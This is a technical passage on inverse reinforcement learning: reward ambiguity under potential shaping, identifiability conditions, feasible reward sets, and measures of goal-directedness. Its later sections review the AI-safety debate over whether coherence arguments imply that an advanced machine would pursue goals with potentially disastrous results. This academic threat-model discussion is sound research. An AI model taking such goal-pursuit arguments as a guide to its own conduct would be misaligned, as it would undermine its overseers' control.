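The converse also holds if the observer knows the transitions, the discount factor and the noise scale σ. Suppose r and r′ lead to the same softmax policy. The rule implies σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so Q − V must be the same for both rewards. Let h = V − V′. Then Q′ = Q − h, and the Bellman equation gives

r′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[V′(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s).

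Two rewards therefore produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for discrete choice in 2002. Cao and colleagues later gave a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

For any function v the observer chooses, exactly one reward fits the behaviour and has v as its value function. Choosing v = 0 gives r = σ log π(a | s). In the example with σ = 1, the agent goes to B 71 per cent of the time, so this reward is −0.34 for going to B and −1.24 for going to A, from either state. Both states have a value of zero, so an agent with this reward has no reason to think ahead, but it behaves exactly like an agent that goes to B for the sake of later rewards.

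Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. The example has four rewards, two independent probabilities and two free numbers, h(A) and h(B). If h is the same in every state, shaping adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless. That leaves n − 1 free numbers that can matter.

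If the agent always takes its best action, even more rewards fit its behaviour. Besides the shaped rewards, a reward of 1 for every action the agent takes and 0 for every other action fits.

### When the ambiguity matters

Suppose an engineer swaps the wires in A, so that the red button now leads to B and the green button keeps the agent in A. With the original reward, the agent presses red and goes to B. With the shaped rewards from the table, it can press green in A for ever and collect 1.8 each time, for a total of 18, while pressing red is worth only 13.7. An agent that starts in B would even take a loss of 1 to get to A. Under softmax choice with σ = 1, the agent stays in A 98 per cent of the time with the shaped rewards, but goes to B 71 per cent of the time with the original reward.

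The problem arises because the table attaches the 1.8 to pressing a button, when it belongs to arriving in B. As Cao and colleagues recall, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment if the shaped reward is r + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. With that form, the 1.8 would have moved to the red button when the wires changed. But an observer who has only fitted a table doesn't know which part of each number comes from the potential.

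Many forecasts are nevertheless the same under r and r′. A toll of a known size changes both rewards by the same amount, so they still differ only by shaping and lead to the same behaviour. If an option disappears while the others work as before, the same argument applies to the remaining options.

| What changes | Do all the fitting rewards give the same forecast? |
|---|---|
| A toll or subsidy of a known size is added | Yes |
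| An option disappears | Yes |
| An action leads somewhere new | Not in general |
| The agent becomes more or less patient | Not in general |
| The reward for one action changes by a given percentage | Not in general |

The predicted effect of closing a bridge therefore depends on whether drivers can still take the turn. If they can't, every fitting reward predicts the same new routes. If they can but end up in a queue at the barrier, the rewards may predict different routes. Predictions can also differ when the agent's patience changes. If γ falls to 0.5 in the two-state example, the original reward predicts that the agent goes to B 62 per cent of the time, while the shaped table predicts 79 per cent.

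The observer can also compare policies in the present environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all rewards that fit the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies from a given state. In the example, under both rewards, an agent that starts in A gets 9 more by going to B and staying there than by never leaving A. The observer needs another assumption or more varied data to infer more than this.

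### An action of known reward

Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, usually the reward of doing nothing. Write a₀ for this action and g(s) for its reward. The softmax rule and the Bellman equation together give

V(s) = g(s) − σ log π(a₀ | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀].

This has the same form as the equation for the value of always taking a₀, with a known quantity in place of the reward, and it has exactly one solution. Substituting that solution into the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward of every other action.

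In the example, suppose the observer knows that the reward for staying is 0 in A and 1 in B. With σ = 1, the equation gives V(A) = 12.4 and V(B) = 13.4, and the formula correctly returns rewards of 0 and 1 for moving. An economist who instead sets the reward for staying to zero in both states gets a reward of 9 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving back. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly and correctly predict the effect of a toll, but after the rewiring they predict that the agent will remain in A and collect a reward of 9 at every step.

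Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which policies the model can fit. But forecasts for new transitions still depend on whether the assumed reward is correct.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that knowing the average reward in each state, for any chosen weighting of the actions, is enough to identify the reward, so the reward of a single action need not be known. For example, a hospital's records of outcomes under standard care could supply the average for doctors' usual mix of treatments. The method then only has to estimate the policy and solve a linear Bellman equation.

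### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, comparing two actions in the same state removes it:

σ [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = γ ( E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b] ).

The choice therefore shows how much more valuable one next state is than another, which is how odds of 9 to 1 fixed the gap between the rewards of A and B. The assumption can also be tested, because there are usually more equations than unknown values.

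An observer can compare the rewards of two states only if the agent's choices connect them. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them from the same state by taking different actions, or if a chain of such links joins them. Cao and colleagues prove that, when transitions are deterministic, the observer can recover a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when all states are linked. The result also covers random transitions if there are enough sufficiently different actions.

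Suppose someone spends every day in one of two offices and every night in one of two flats. Her choices show which office and which flat she prefers, but not whether she prefers being at work to being at home, because she never chooses between the two. Adding c to the reward of each flat and subtracting c/γ from the reward of each office leaves her behaviour unchanged.

### Learning the potential as well as the reward

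Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, tries to separate the reward from the potential during training. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from those of a learner. Its score for a step from s to s′ is

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and its odds that the step came from the expert are exp(f) divided by the learner's probability of taking the action. The learner in turn adjusts its policy to raise these odds. After training, the observer keeps g as the reward and discards h.

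If training succeeds completely, the learner copies the expert and the classifier can do no better than chance. Then f equals log π(a | s) for the expert's policy. In the two-state example with σ = 1, f must be −0.34 for steps to B and −1.24 for steps to A. If we set h(A) = 0, the steps from A give g(A) = −1.24 and h(B) = 1, and the steps from B then give g(B) = −0.24. The learned reward is therefore 1 higher for B than for A, which matches the true difference.

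Kang points out that the classifier learns only log π(a | s), which the observer could have estimated directly from the expert's choices. Recovering the reward from log π(a | s) depends on the assumptions made about the reward. If g could also depend on the action, it could offset any change in h, and the ambiguity would return. Kang's proof that g is correct requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, linked states and training that reaches its exact solution. With random transitions, f varies with the next state but log π(a | s) does not, so the two may never match. Replacing h(s′) with its expected value solves that problem, but the observer still needs actions with sufficiently varied effects.

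Fu and colleagues aimed to learn what they called a disentangled reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates their definition: the learned reward must lead to the same optimal policy as the true one under every set of transitions in some chosen class. Fu and colleagues tested for this by training a reward on a simulated four-legged "ant" that runs forward, disabling two of its legs, and training a new policy with the learned reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeats the test with a variant of the method, explains that the ant has to change its gait because it cannot move sideways without its front legs.

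The disabled ant learned to move forward with a state-only reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In a second test, the experimenters moved the opening in a maze. Rewards that depended on actions as well as states led the agent back to the old path, which was now blocked. This is the same mistake as rewarding the green button after the wires have changed.

The size of the advantage is less certain. *f-IRL* (2020) could not match the performance that Fu and colleagues had reported for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on the ant, although rewards from its own method did transfer. The ant test also covers only one change to the body, so a reward that helps an injured ant run may not satisfy the definition for a wide class of transitions.

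### A second environment

Another approach is to watch agents with the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors. The difference between a fitted reward and the true one must then be a shaping term in both environments. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, the ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward table in the same way.

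In the two-state example, behaviour under two discount factors is enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. Let h be the potential for discount factor γ₁ and k the potential for γ₂. Both must produce the same change in each of the four rewards. Write H for h(B) − h(A) and K for k(B) − k(A). Comparing the red and green buttons in A gives γ₁H = γ₂K. Comparing the red button in A with the red button in B gives (1 − γ₁)H = (1 − γ₂)K. Adding the two equations gives H = K, and since the discount factors differ, H and K must both be zero. Each potential is therefore the same in both states and changes every reward by the same constant. Watching the agent before and after the wires change in A would also determine the reward up to a constant.

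Cao and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2021. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check the theorem's condition by computing the rank of a matrix, which is its number of linearly independent columns. Each action contributes a block of rows with I − γ₁T₁ beside I − γ₂T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the action's transition tables in the two environments. These blocks are stacked to form the matrix. With n states, it has 2n columns, one for each state's unknown value in each environment. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, which is one less than the number of columns because the constant remains undetermined.

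The condition held for all 100 pairs of environments that Rolland and colleagues generated at random, with 18 states and five actions. With real data, two environments can meet the condition and still be too similar to help, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward. The observer also has to know both agents' discount factors and assume that the agents have the same reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent while its environment changes, which makes that assumption more plausible.

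Some features of a reward remain hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A driver's routes may show how rain affects the driver's preferences among roads, but not whether the driver likes rainy days. An observer doesn't need to know this to predict the routes.

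Rolland and colleagues show exactly when such gaps don't matter. All rewards that fit the observed environments predict the right policy in a new one if and only if watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never fully identified, but after four experts had faced different wind patterns, a fifth added no information. A reward fitted to the four then gave the right policy for a new wind pattern.

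Their second test used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. Identifying the reward would have required a rank of 799, and data from two firms facing different amounts of variation gave only 552. Yet the fitted rewards correctly predicted investment by a third firm whose productivity varied far more. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), data from the same two firms were enough to identify it exactly.

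These results apply to finite state and action spaces. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results on identifying rewards to general spaces, including continuous ones.

### A deadline

A known end date can replace a second environment, because the agent's behaviour changes as the end approaches. Suppose the two-state agent has two steps left, σ = 1, and nothing after the end has any value. Under the original reward, it goes to B 71 per cent of the time on the first of these steps and chooses evenly on the last, when it has no reason to prefer either button. Under the shaped reward, it would press green 86 per cent of the time on the last step in A, because no later reward cancels the 1.8. The two rewards therefore predict different behaviour in the same environment.

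Kim, Garg and colleagues studied this case for deterministic transitions in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random ones. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know the reward for the final state. With deterministic transitions, it is then enough that the agent can reach every state, that it can return to its starting state by loops whose lengths have no common factor, and that the deadline is far enough away. Loops of two and three steps meet the condition on lengths, as does a single action that leaves the agent in its starting state.

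The worker with two flats and two offices fails this condition because all her loops have an even number of steps. Her behaviour still doesn't show whether she prefers work to home, even with a deadline.

### Choosing the simplest reward

The ambiguity is worse when the reward can change over time, because there is a new potential at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and extends a constant reward backwards for as long as it fits the policy. When it no longer fits, the algorithm records a change and starts a new constant reward from there. They prove that no reward that fits the policy has fewer changes.

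In a 25-cell grid with 50 time steps and five changes, the algorithm found every change when given the exact policy. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded paths, it needed eight million of them to find every change. With 200,000 paths it found only about one change on average, because a simpler reward was compatible with the uncertain estimates.

Shehab and colleagues also looked for rewards with as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance. They fitted a reward in an open grid, then used it to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers and in one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. The table gives the log-likelihood of behaviour that is optimal for the true reward (higher is better).

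| Source of the prediction | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum entropy, constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Reward with gradually changing weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The reward with few features did almost as well as the true one. Both older methods predicted behaviour around barriers less well than assuming the agent would keep its old policy, so fitting a reward doesn't guarantee better predictions in a new environment. The experiment suited the new method because the true reward had only two features. When the true reward is complicated, the simplest reward that fits the behaviour may well be wrong.

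### Keeping the whole set

An observer who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can keep every reward that fits, called the feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct this set from several imperfect agents, without assuming softmax choice. For each demonstrator, the observer states a limit ε on how far its average discounted reward per step falls short of the best possible. A reward r is feasible if there are numbers v(s) such that

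v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state and action, and

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − (the demonstrator's average reward) ≤ ε for every demonstrator.

Any v that satisfies the first line is at least as high as the best achievable value, so the second line ensures that no demonstrator falls short of that best value by more than its limit. All the conditions are linear in r and v. The method requires rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 so that ε has a fixed meaning.

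In the two-state example with state-only rewards, let x be the reward of B minus that of A. The demonstrator starts in A and chooses B with probability 0.9 at every step, so it spends 81 per cent of its discounted time in B, compared with 90 per cent for an agent that always chooses B. It therefore falls short of the optimum by 0.09x if B is better and by 0.81|x| if A is better. If the shortfall can be at most 0.02, x must lie between −0.025 and 0.22, so the behaviour of this imperfect demonstrator almost rules out a preference for A.

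The result depends on the stated limit. If x is really 0.2, the shortfall is 0.018. An observer who set the limit at 0.01 would conclude that x is at most 0.11 and exclude the true reward.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its own limit, on previously unseen state-action pairs. They also show that enough varied demonstrators can narrow the set to rewards under which the true optimal policy is optimal or nearly so, even if no single demonstrator is close to optimal. In some of the cases they construct, maximum entropy and ranking methods continue to make a substantial error while the feasible set narrows towards the right rewards.

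A reward that is equal everywhere is always in the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, so training a machine on a single reward requires a further rule for choosing one. An observer making a forecast can keep the whole set and report either the predictions that all its rewards share or the range of their predictions.

### Comparison with Afriat's utilities

Varian's forecasts for shoppers follow the same principle, and the mathematics is similar. Both sets come from linear inequalities. Afriat's inequalities have an unknown u and λ for each visit, and those for feasible rewards have an unknown value for each state.

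However, the sets shrink for different reasons. A shopper's records usually include many different budgets, which narrow the set of utilities. Recording a driver for longer in one unchanging city gives a more precise estimate of the policy but leaves the n free numbers, much like watching a shopper who faces the same prices and income every week. Observing the driver under new transitions or a different discount factor narrows the set of rewards, as a new budget does for utilities, provided the change affects the driver's choices.

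## Can any behaviour at all be given a utility?

An observer can always write down some rewards that fit an agent's behaviour without learning anything about what the agent wants. The simplest is a constant utility, which fits a falling stone as well as it fits a shopper or a driver, and would fit equally well whatever they did.

### Utilities copied from the behaviour

A different construction makes the observed behaviour the only optimal one. Let h be the whole history of states and actions so far, and define

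U(h, a) = 1 if the agent takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives a utility of 1 at every step, and any other behaviour receives less. But computing this U requires already knowing what the agent does, so it adds nothing to a record of the behaviour. Similarly, any linear control law u = −kx is optimal for the cost (u + kx)², but writing down that cost requires already knowing k.

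This construction needs an agent that always does the same thing after the same history. For an agent whose choices are partly random, the softmax version is the reward that the formula of Cao and colleagues gives for v = 0. If the agent takes every action with some positive probability and σ = 1, this reward is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

To check that this reward produces the policy π, try V(s) = 0 in every state. The soft Bellman equation then gives

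Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ × 0 = log π(a | s)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) = log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0.

The softmax rule therefore gives each action the probability exp Q(s, a) = π(a | s), which confirms the guess. A driver who tosses a coin at every junction gets a reward of log ½ ≈ −0.69 for each turn.

### What makes an attribution refutable

An observer has to rule out these constructions in advance to be able to conclude that an agent is not maximising anything. Each of the theories so far does this by restricting the utility.

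| Setting | What fits everything | Restriction | What the restriction rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | A constant utility | The utility is non-satiated | Cycles that contain a strict preference |
| Linear control with a = b = 1 | The cost (u + kx)² | The cost is quadratic, with no product of state and control | Gains between 1 and 2 |
| Two-state example, no randomness | 1 for whatever the agent does | The reward depends only on the state and isn't constant | Always staying, and always moving |
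| Two-state example, softmax choice | log π(a \| s) | The reward depends only on the state | Choosing B more often from one state than from the other |

In the third row, an agent that always stays passes up B when it is in A, and A when it is in B. Both choices are optimal only if the two states have equal rewards. The same is true of an agent that always moves. The restriction therefore excludes these two of the example's four deterministic policies.

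Failing GARP is the most damaging of these results because it rules out every non-satiated utility over bundles. The other failures may rule out only the assumed form of the cost or reward. A gain of 1.5 is optimal for a cost with fourth powers, and an agent that always stays put may dislike moving, which a reward that depends on actions can express.

GARP needs more than non-satiation to be a test. The observer must know the budgets, some of the budgets must cross, and there must be more than one good. As Krishnamurthy notes, if there is only one good, any increasing utility fits someone who spends the whole budget on it.

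GARP also assumes that the options stay the same from one visit to the next. The Monday and Friday shopper contradicted herself because four loaves and a litre of milk counted as the same basket on both days. If her utility can depend on the day, Monday's basket and Friday's are different options, and she never had to choose between them. Her purchases then fit the utility 2a + b on Mondays and a + 2b on Fridays. If the options are described in enough detail, any list of purchases satisfies GARP.

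### A reward for an agent that has none

Choice data can fail a GARP test, but standard inverse reinforcement learning has no such test. As Rawat and Rust note, it assumes that the agent is maximising a reward, so the software returns one whether or not the assumption is true.

Suppose an agent in the two-state example chooses B 90 per cent of the time from A and 50 per cent of the time from B. No state-only reward produces this behaviour under the softmax rule. Maximum causal entropy, with "in B" as its only feature, still returns an answer. Starting from A, the agent has a discounted total of 5.96 for that feature. The model matches this total with a weight of 0.75, which implies that the agent chooses B 66 per cent of the time from either state. That is wrong in both states, but the algorithm converges and reports no error, so an observer would notice only by comparing the predicted probabilities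 with the actual ones.

If the reward may also depend on the action, even this check rules nothing out, because the reward log π(a | s) fits any policy π perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states that when the agent doesn't follow the assumed model of choice, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

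### Does avoiding sure losses imply having a goal?

The same problem is central to a dispute about advanced AI. The dispute began with the idea that an agent without consistent preferences will waste resources. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates this with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will spend a lot of money on taxis and end up back at the start. More generally, if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behaviour, the agent is supposed to be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in some cases.

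The argument doesn't determine which ranking the agent should have. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that three pizza toppings have six consistent orderings, and any of them would keep the agent from paying for swaps that return it to the topping it started with. Still, some people argued that a machine much cleverer than its makers would correct any wasteful inconsistency the makers could notice, so it would look to the makers like a maximiser of expected utility. They concluded that it would pursue some goal, with potentially disastrous results if the goal was even slightly wrong.

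Rohin Shah (2018) used the utility over histories in his reply, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Because U(h, a) can be chosen to fit any behaviour, learning that an AI maximises some utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise a utility, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit them, but neither seems to have a goal.

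Shah also explains why this doesn't make the best-known theorem in the area pointless. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms must rank the gambles by the expected value of some utility. When nothing is uncertain, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences over outcomes. If an outcome is a whole history, the observer can satisfy that requirement by ranking what the agent did above everything it could have done instead. For example, the observer could assume that Omohundro's traveller likes riding round the bay.

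In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) accepts this reasoning but thinks it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. Several people have tried to identify such a connection.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) assumes a world without randomness and an agent that cares only about the state at some final time. Under these assumptions, some behaviour can be shown to be incoherent. In the two-state example, an agent that always stays could have finished in B when it started in A, and in A when it started in B. If it is maximising a utility, the two final states must be equally good, so the agent is indifferent to everything it can affect.

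The restriction assumes a lot about what the agent cares about. Someone who wants an election to be fair, whoever wins, cares about how the result comes about, which a snapshot of the final state may not record. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility would depend only on such snapshots. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) considered two definitions of coherence, one based on states and the other on whole histories, and concluded that Shah was broadly right. He later lost confidence in the two definitions.

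Shah himself expects an AI that maximises an explicitly represented utility to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a utility must be fairly simple. A utility over histories can be enormous. An agent that makes 20 choices between two actions can face 2²⁰ − 1 different histories, more than a million, and U needs an entry for each. But simplicity alone doesn't exclude the twitching robot, whose utility is 1 for twitching and 0 for anything else. The robot differs from a goal-directed agent in that its utility is no simpler than a direct description of what it does.

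Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goals but argues that it still pushes agents towards them. Training is one source of this pressure. If developers score an AI by the results it achieves, training will tend to remove circular trades, even though those trades maximise some utility over histories. This is a good reason to expect AI systems trained this way to have goals, but it depends on how people build AI, not on a theorem about coherence.

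*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) also objects to the starting point, pointing out that the theorems usually cited don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. An agent can avoid them without being able to rank every pair of options. Suppose someone prefers a seaside flat to a slightly smaller one, but can't rank either against a flat in the city. They aren't indifferent between the larger seaside flat and the city flat, because then they would prefer the city flat to the smaller seaside one. Swapping the larger seaside flat for the city flat, and then the city flat for the smaller seaside one, would be a sure loss. They can avoid it by never accepting anything worse than what they have already given up.

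Shah's conclusion therefore holds logically. Whether a particular system has goals depends on whether a utility describes its behaviour better than the alternatives, and researchers have proposed ways to measure this.

### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires is justified when it helps to predict what the thing will do. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a calculation by comparing two ways of describing a system. A "device" is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from past inputs and outputs. An "agent" has a utility and usually takes the best action according to that utility, but does something else with probability ε.

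Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. The neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe by its mechanism or by a goal.

Let M_agent be the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the recorded behaviour, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and M_device the same average for devices. If agents and devices are equally plausible at first, Bayes' rule gives

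P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

A family of hypotheses that could fit almost any record gives each record a low probability, so this formula penalises descriptions made to fit after the fact.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and every value of ε is equally likely. Under the device hypotheses, its next move can depend on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead.

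Suppose the triangle is already heading right and takes 12 more steps along an empty corridor towards the only balloon in that direction, without yet reaching it. The formulas give these steps a probability of ¼ × 1/13 = 1/52 under the agent family, where ¼ is the probability of picking that balloon and 1/13 comes from averaging over ε. The probability under the device family is 1/455, because that family includes rules that would have sent the triangle elsewhere. The odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of an agent.

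Attributing a goal is justified when it explains different actions in different situations. If the corridor turns upwards after six steps, the agent's probability is still 1/52, since the same goal explains the turn. A device needs separate rules for moving right, for meeting the wall and for moving up, so its probability falls to 1/18,816. The odds in favour of the agent rise to about 360 to 1.

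The table gives the negative log-probability of six recorded paths under each family, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

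The method classifies the inefficient path as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach. It also classifies the path that changes direction as an agent's, but only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal in that case. With a fixed goal, the figure for an agent is 92.1, and the method classifies the path as a device's.

The random walk has a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, but this figure only compares the two families, and both fit the walk poorly. Giving all four moves equal probability at every step would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either family.

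The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. A triangle whose goal was to stay close to walls would count as a device here, because the only goals on the list were balloons. Orseau and colleagues suggest a general version that includes every computable rule and utility and gives shorter descriptions more weight. But if slow computation isn't penalised, any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding one fixed program that works out the best action for a given utility. The length of that program then limits the advantage of the agent description, however long the record. Penalising slow computation weakens this limit, but the penalty doesn't cover an agent's calculation of the best action, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues would correct for this by penalising complicated utilities more heavily. They regard the final probability as subjective,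 because it depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also build on Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but they compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a mechanism. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a utility improves predictions of an agent's actions.

For a given utility U, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy can achieve and take the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are the softmax policies π_β, where β = 1/σ says how closely the agent pursues U. If the agent has k actions at each step, its score is

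MEG(π) = the maximum over β of E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/k) ) ],

where the average is over what the agent actually does.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it with probability 0.8. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which reproduces the probability of 0.8 exactly. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. Ten trials would typically raise the odds of the cheese hypothesis over chance by a factor of about 7 for the first mouse and 1,024 for the second.

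Doubling U halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. In the usual maximum entropy model with β fixed at 1, doubling U would make the successful mouse look more goal-directed. MEG is zero if the agent acts completely at random or can't affect the utility. It is highest, at log k per decision, when the agent always takes the uniquely best action. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

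To compute MEG, a program starts with some β and solves the soft Bellman equation. It raises β if the real agent achieves more utility than the model, lowers it if the agent achieves less, and repeats. If the utility is unknown, the program also searches a class of utilities for the one with the highest score. When a neural network represents the utility, the search may miss the best utility, so the result is a lower bound on MEG.

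MacDermott and colleagues exclude trivial utilities by restricting which variables a utility may depend on, for example by allowing states but not actions. If utilities could depend on the agent's own actions and the class of utilities were flexible enough, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

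The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As the agent's actions were made more random, its score fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best state-based utility the program could find.

In another test the agent always acted optimally, but the goal grew from one square to as many as four. Its score for the true reward fell, because more policies do well at an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown utility stayed high. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. The utility with the highest score can therefore be narrower than the one the agent was optimising.

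A theorem in the same paper shows that if an agent's actions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, its MEG score for the intermediate variable is at least as high as its score for the target. For example, if a mouse's movements affect its weight only through the cheese it eats, it will look at least as goal-directed towards cheese as towards gaining weight. MEG therefore also can't distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

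A high score also doesn't rule out a simple reflex. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese without any plan scores 0.69 if the reflex always works. Orseau and colleagues' comparison is better suited to testing whether behaviour is a reflex, because it includes the reflex among its hypotheses.

A low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong variables. A small change in the agent can also change the score a great deal. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different places, where a utility predicts their actions to different degrees. The program also has to run policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough. The calculation may be impractical for large systems.

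MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment and observing how the agent adapts. A goal that the agent really has should still predict its behaviour after the change, whereas one that only happened to fit its earlier behaviour may not. Kenton and colleagues used this approach in 2023, but their test only classifies systems as agents or non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues also plan to apply MEG to utilities that depend on a neural network's internal states, which would use information beyond the network's behaviour.

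## What if the agent is biased or misinformed?

An agent can have a goal and still pursue it badly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would conclude that he underestimated the work, but his behaviour also fits a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who attributes the delay to impatience might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

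### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

Any reward fits any policy, because the planner might produce that policy whatever the reward is. In the two-state example, an agent that goes to B and stays there could be any of the following.

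| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best policy for its reward | 1 in B, 0 in A |
| Chooses the worst policy for its reward | −1 in B, 0 in A |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every action that leads to B, 0 for the others |
| Always goes to B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

Observing the agent in a second environment often narrows the set of rewards that differ by shaping, but it can't distinguish the first two rows. The policy that minimises −R also maximises R, so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R behave identically in every environment.

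Someone who only wants to predict the agent can ignore the difference, but it matters to someone building a machine to maximise the inferred reward on the agent's behalf, because under the second row the machine would keep the agent out of B. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward for which it falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall. For example, a waiter who has no idea whether a customer wants tea or coffee can do no better than toss a coin.

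### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

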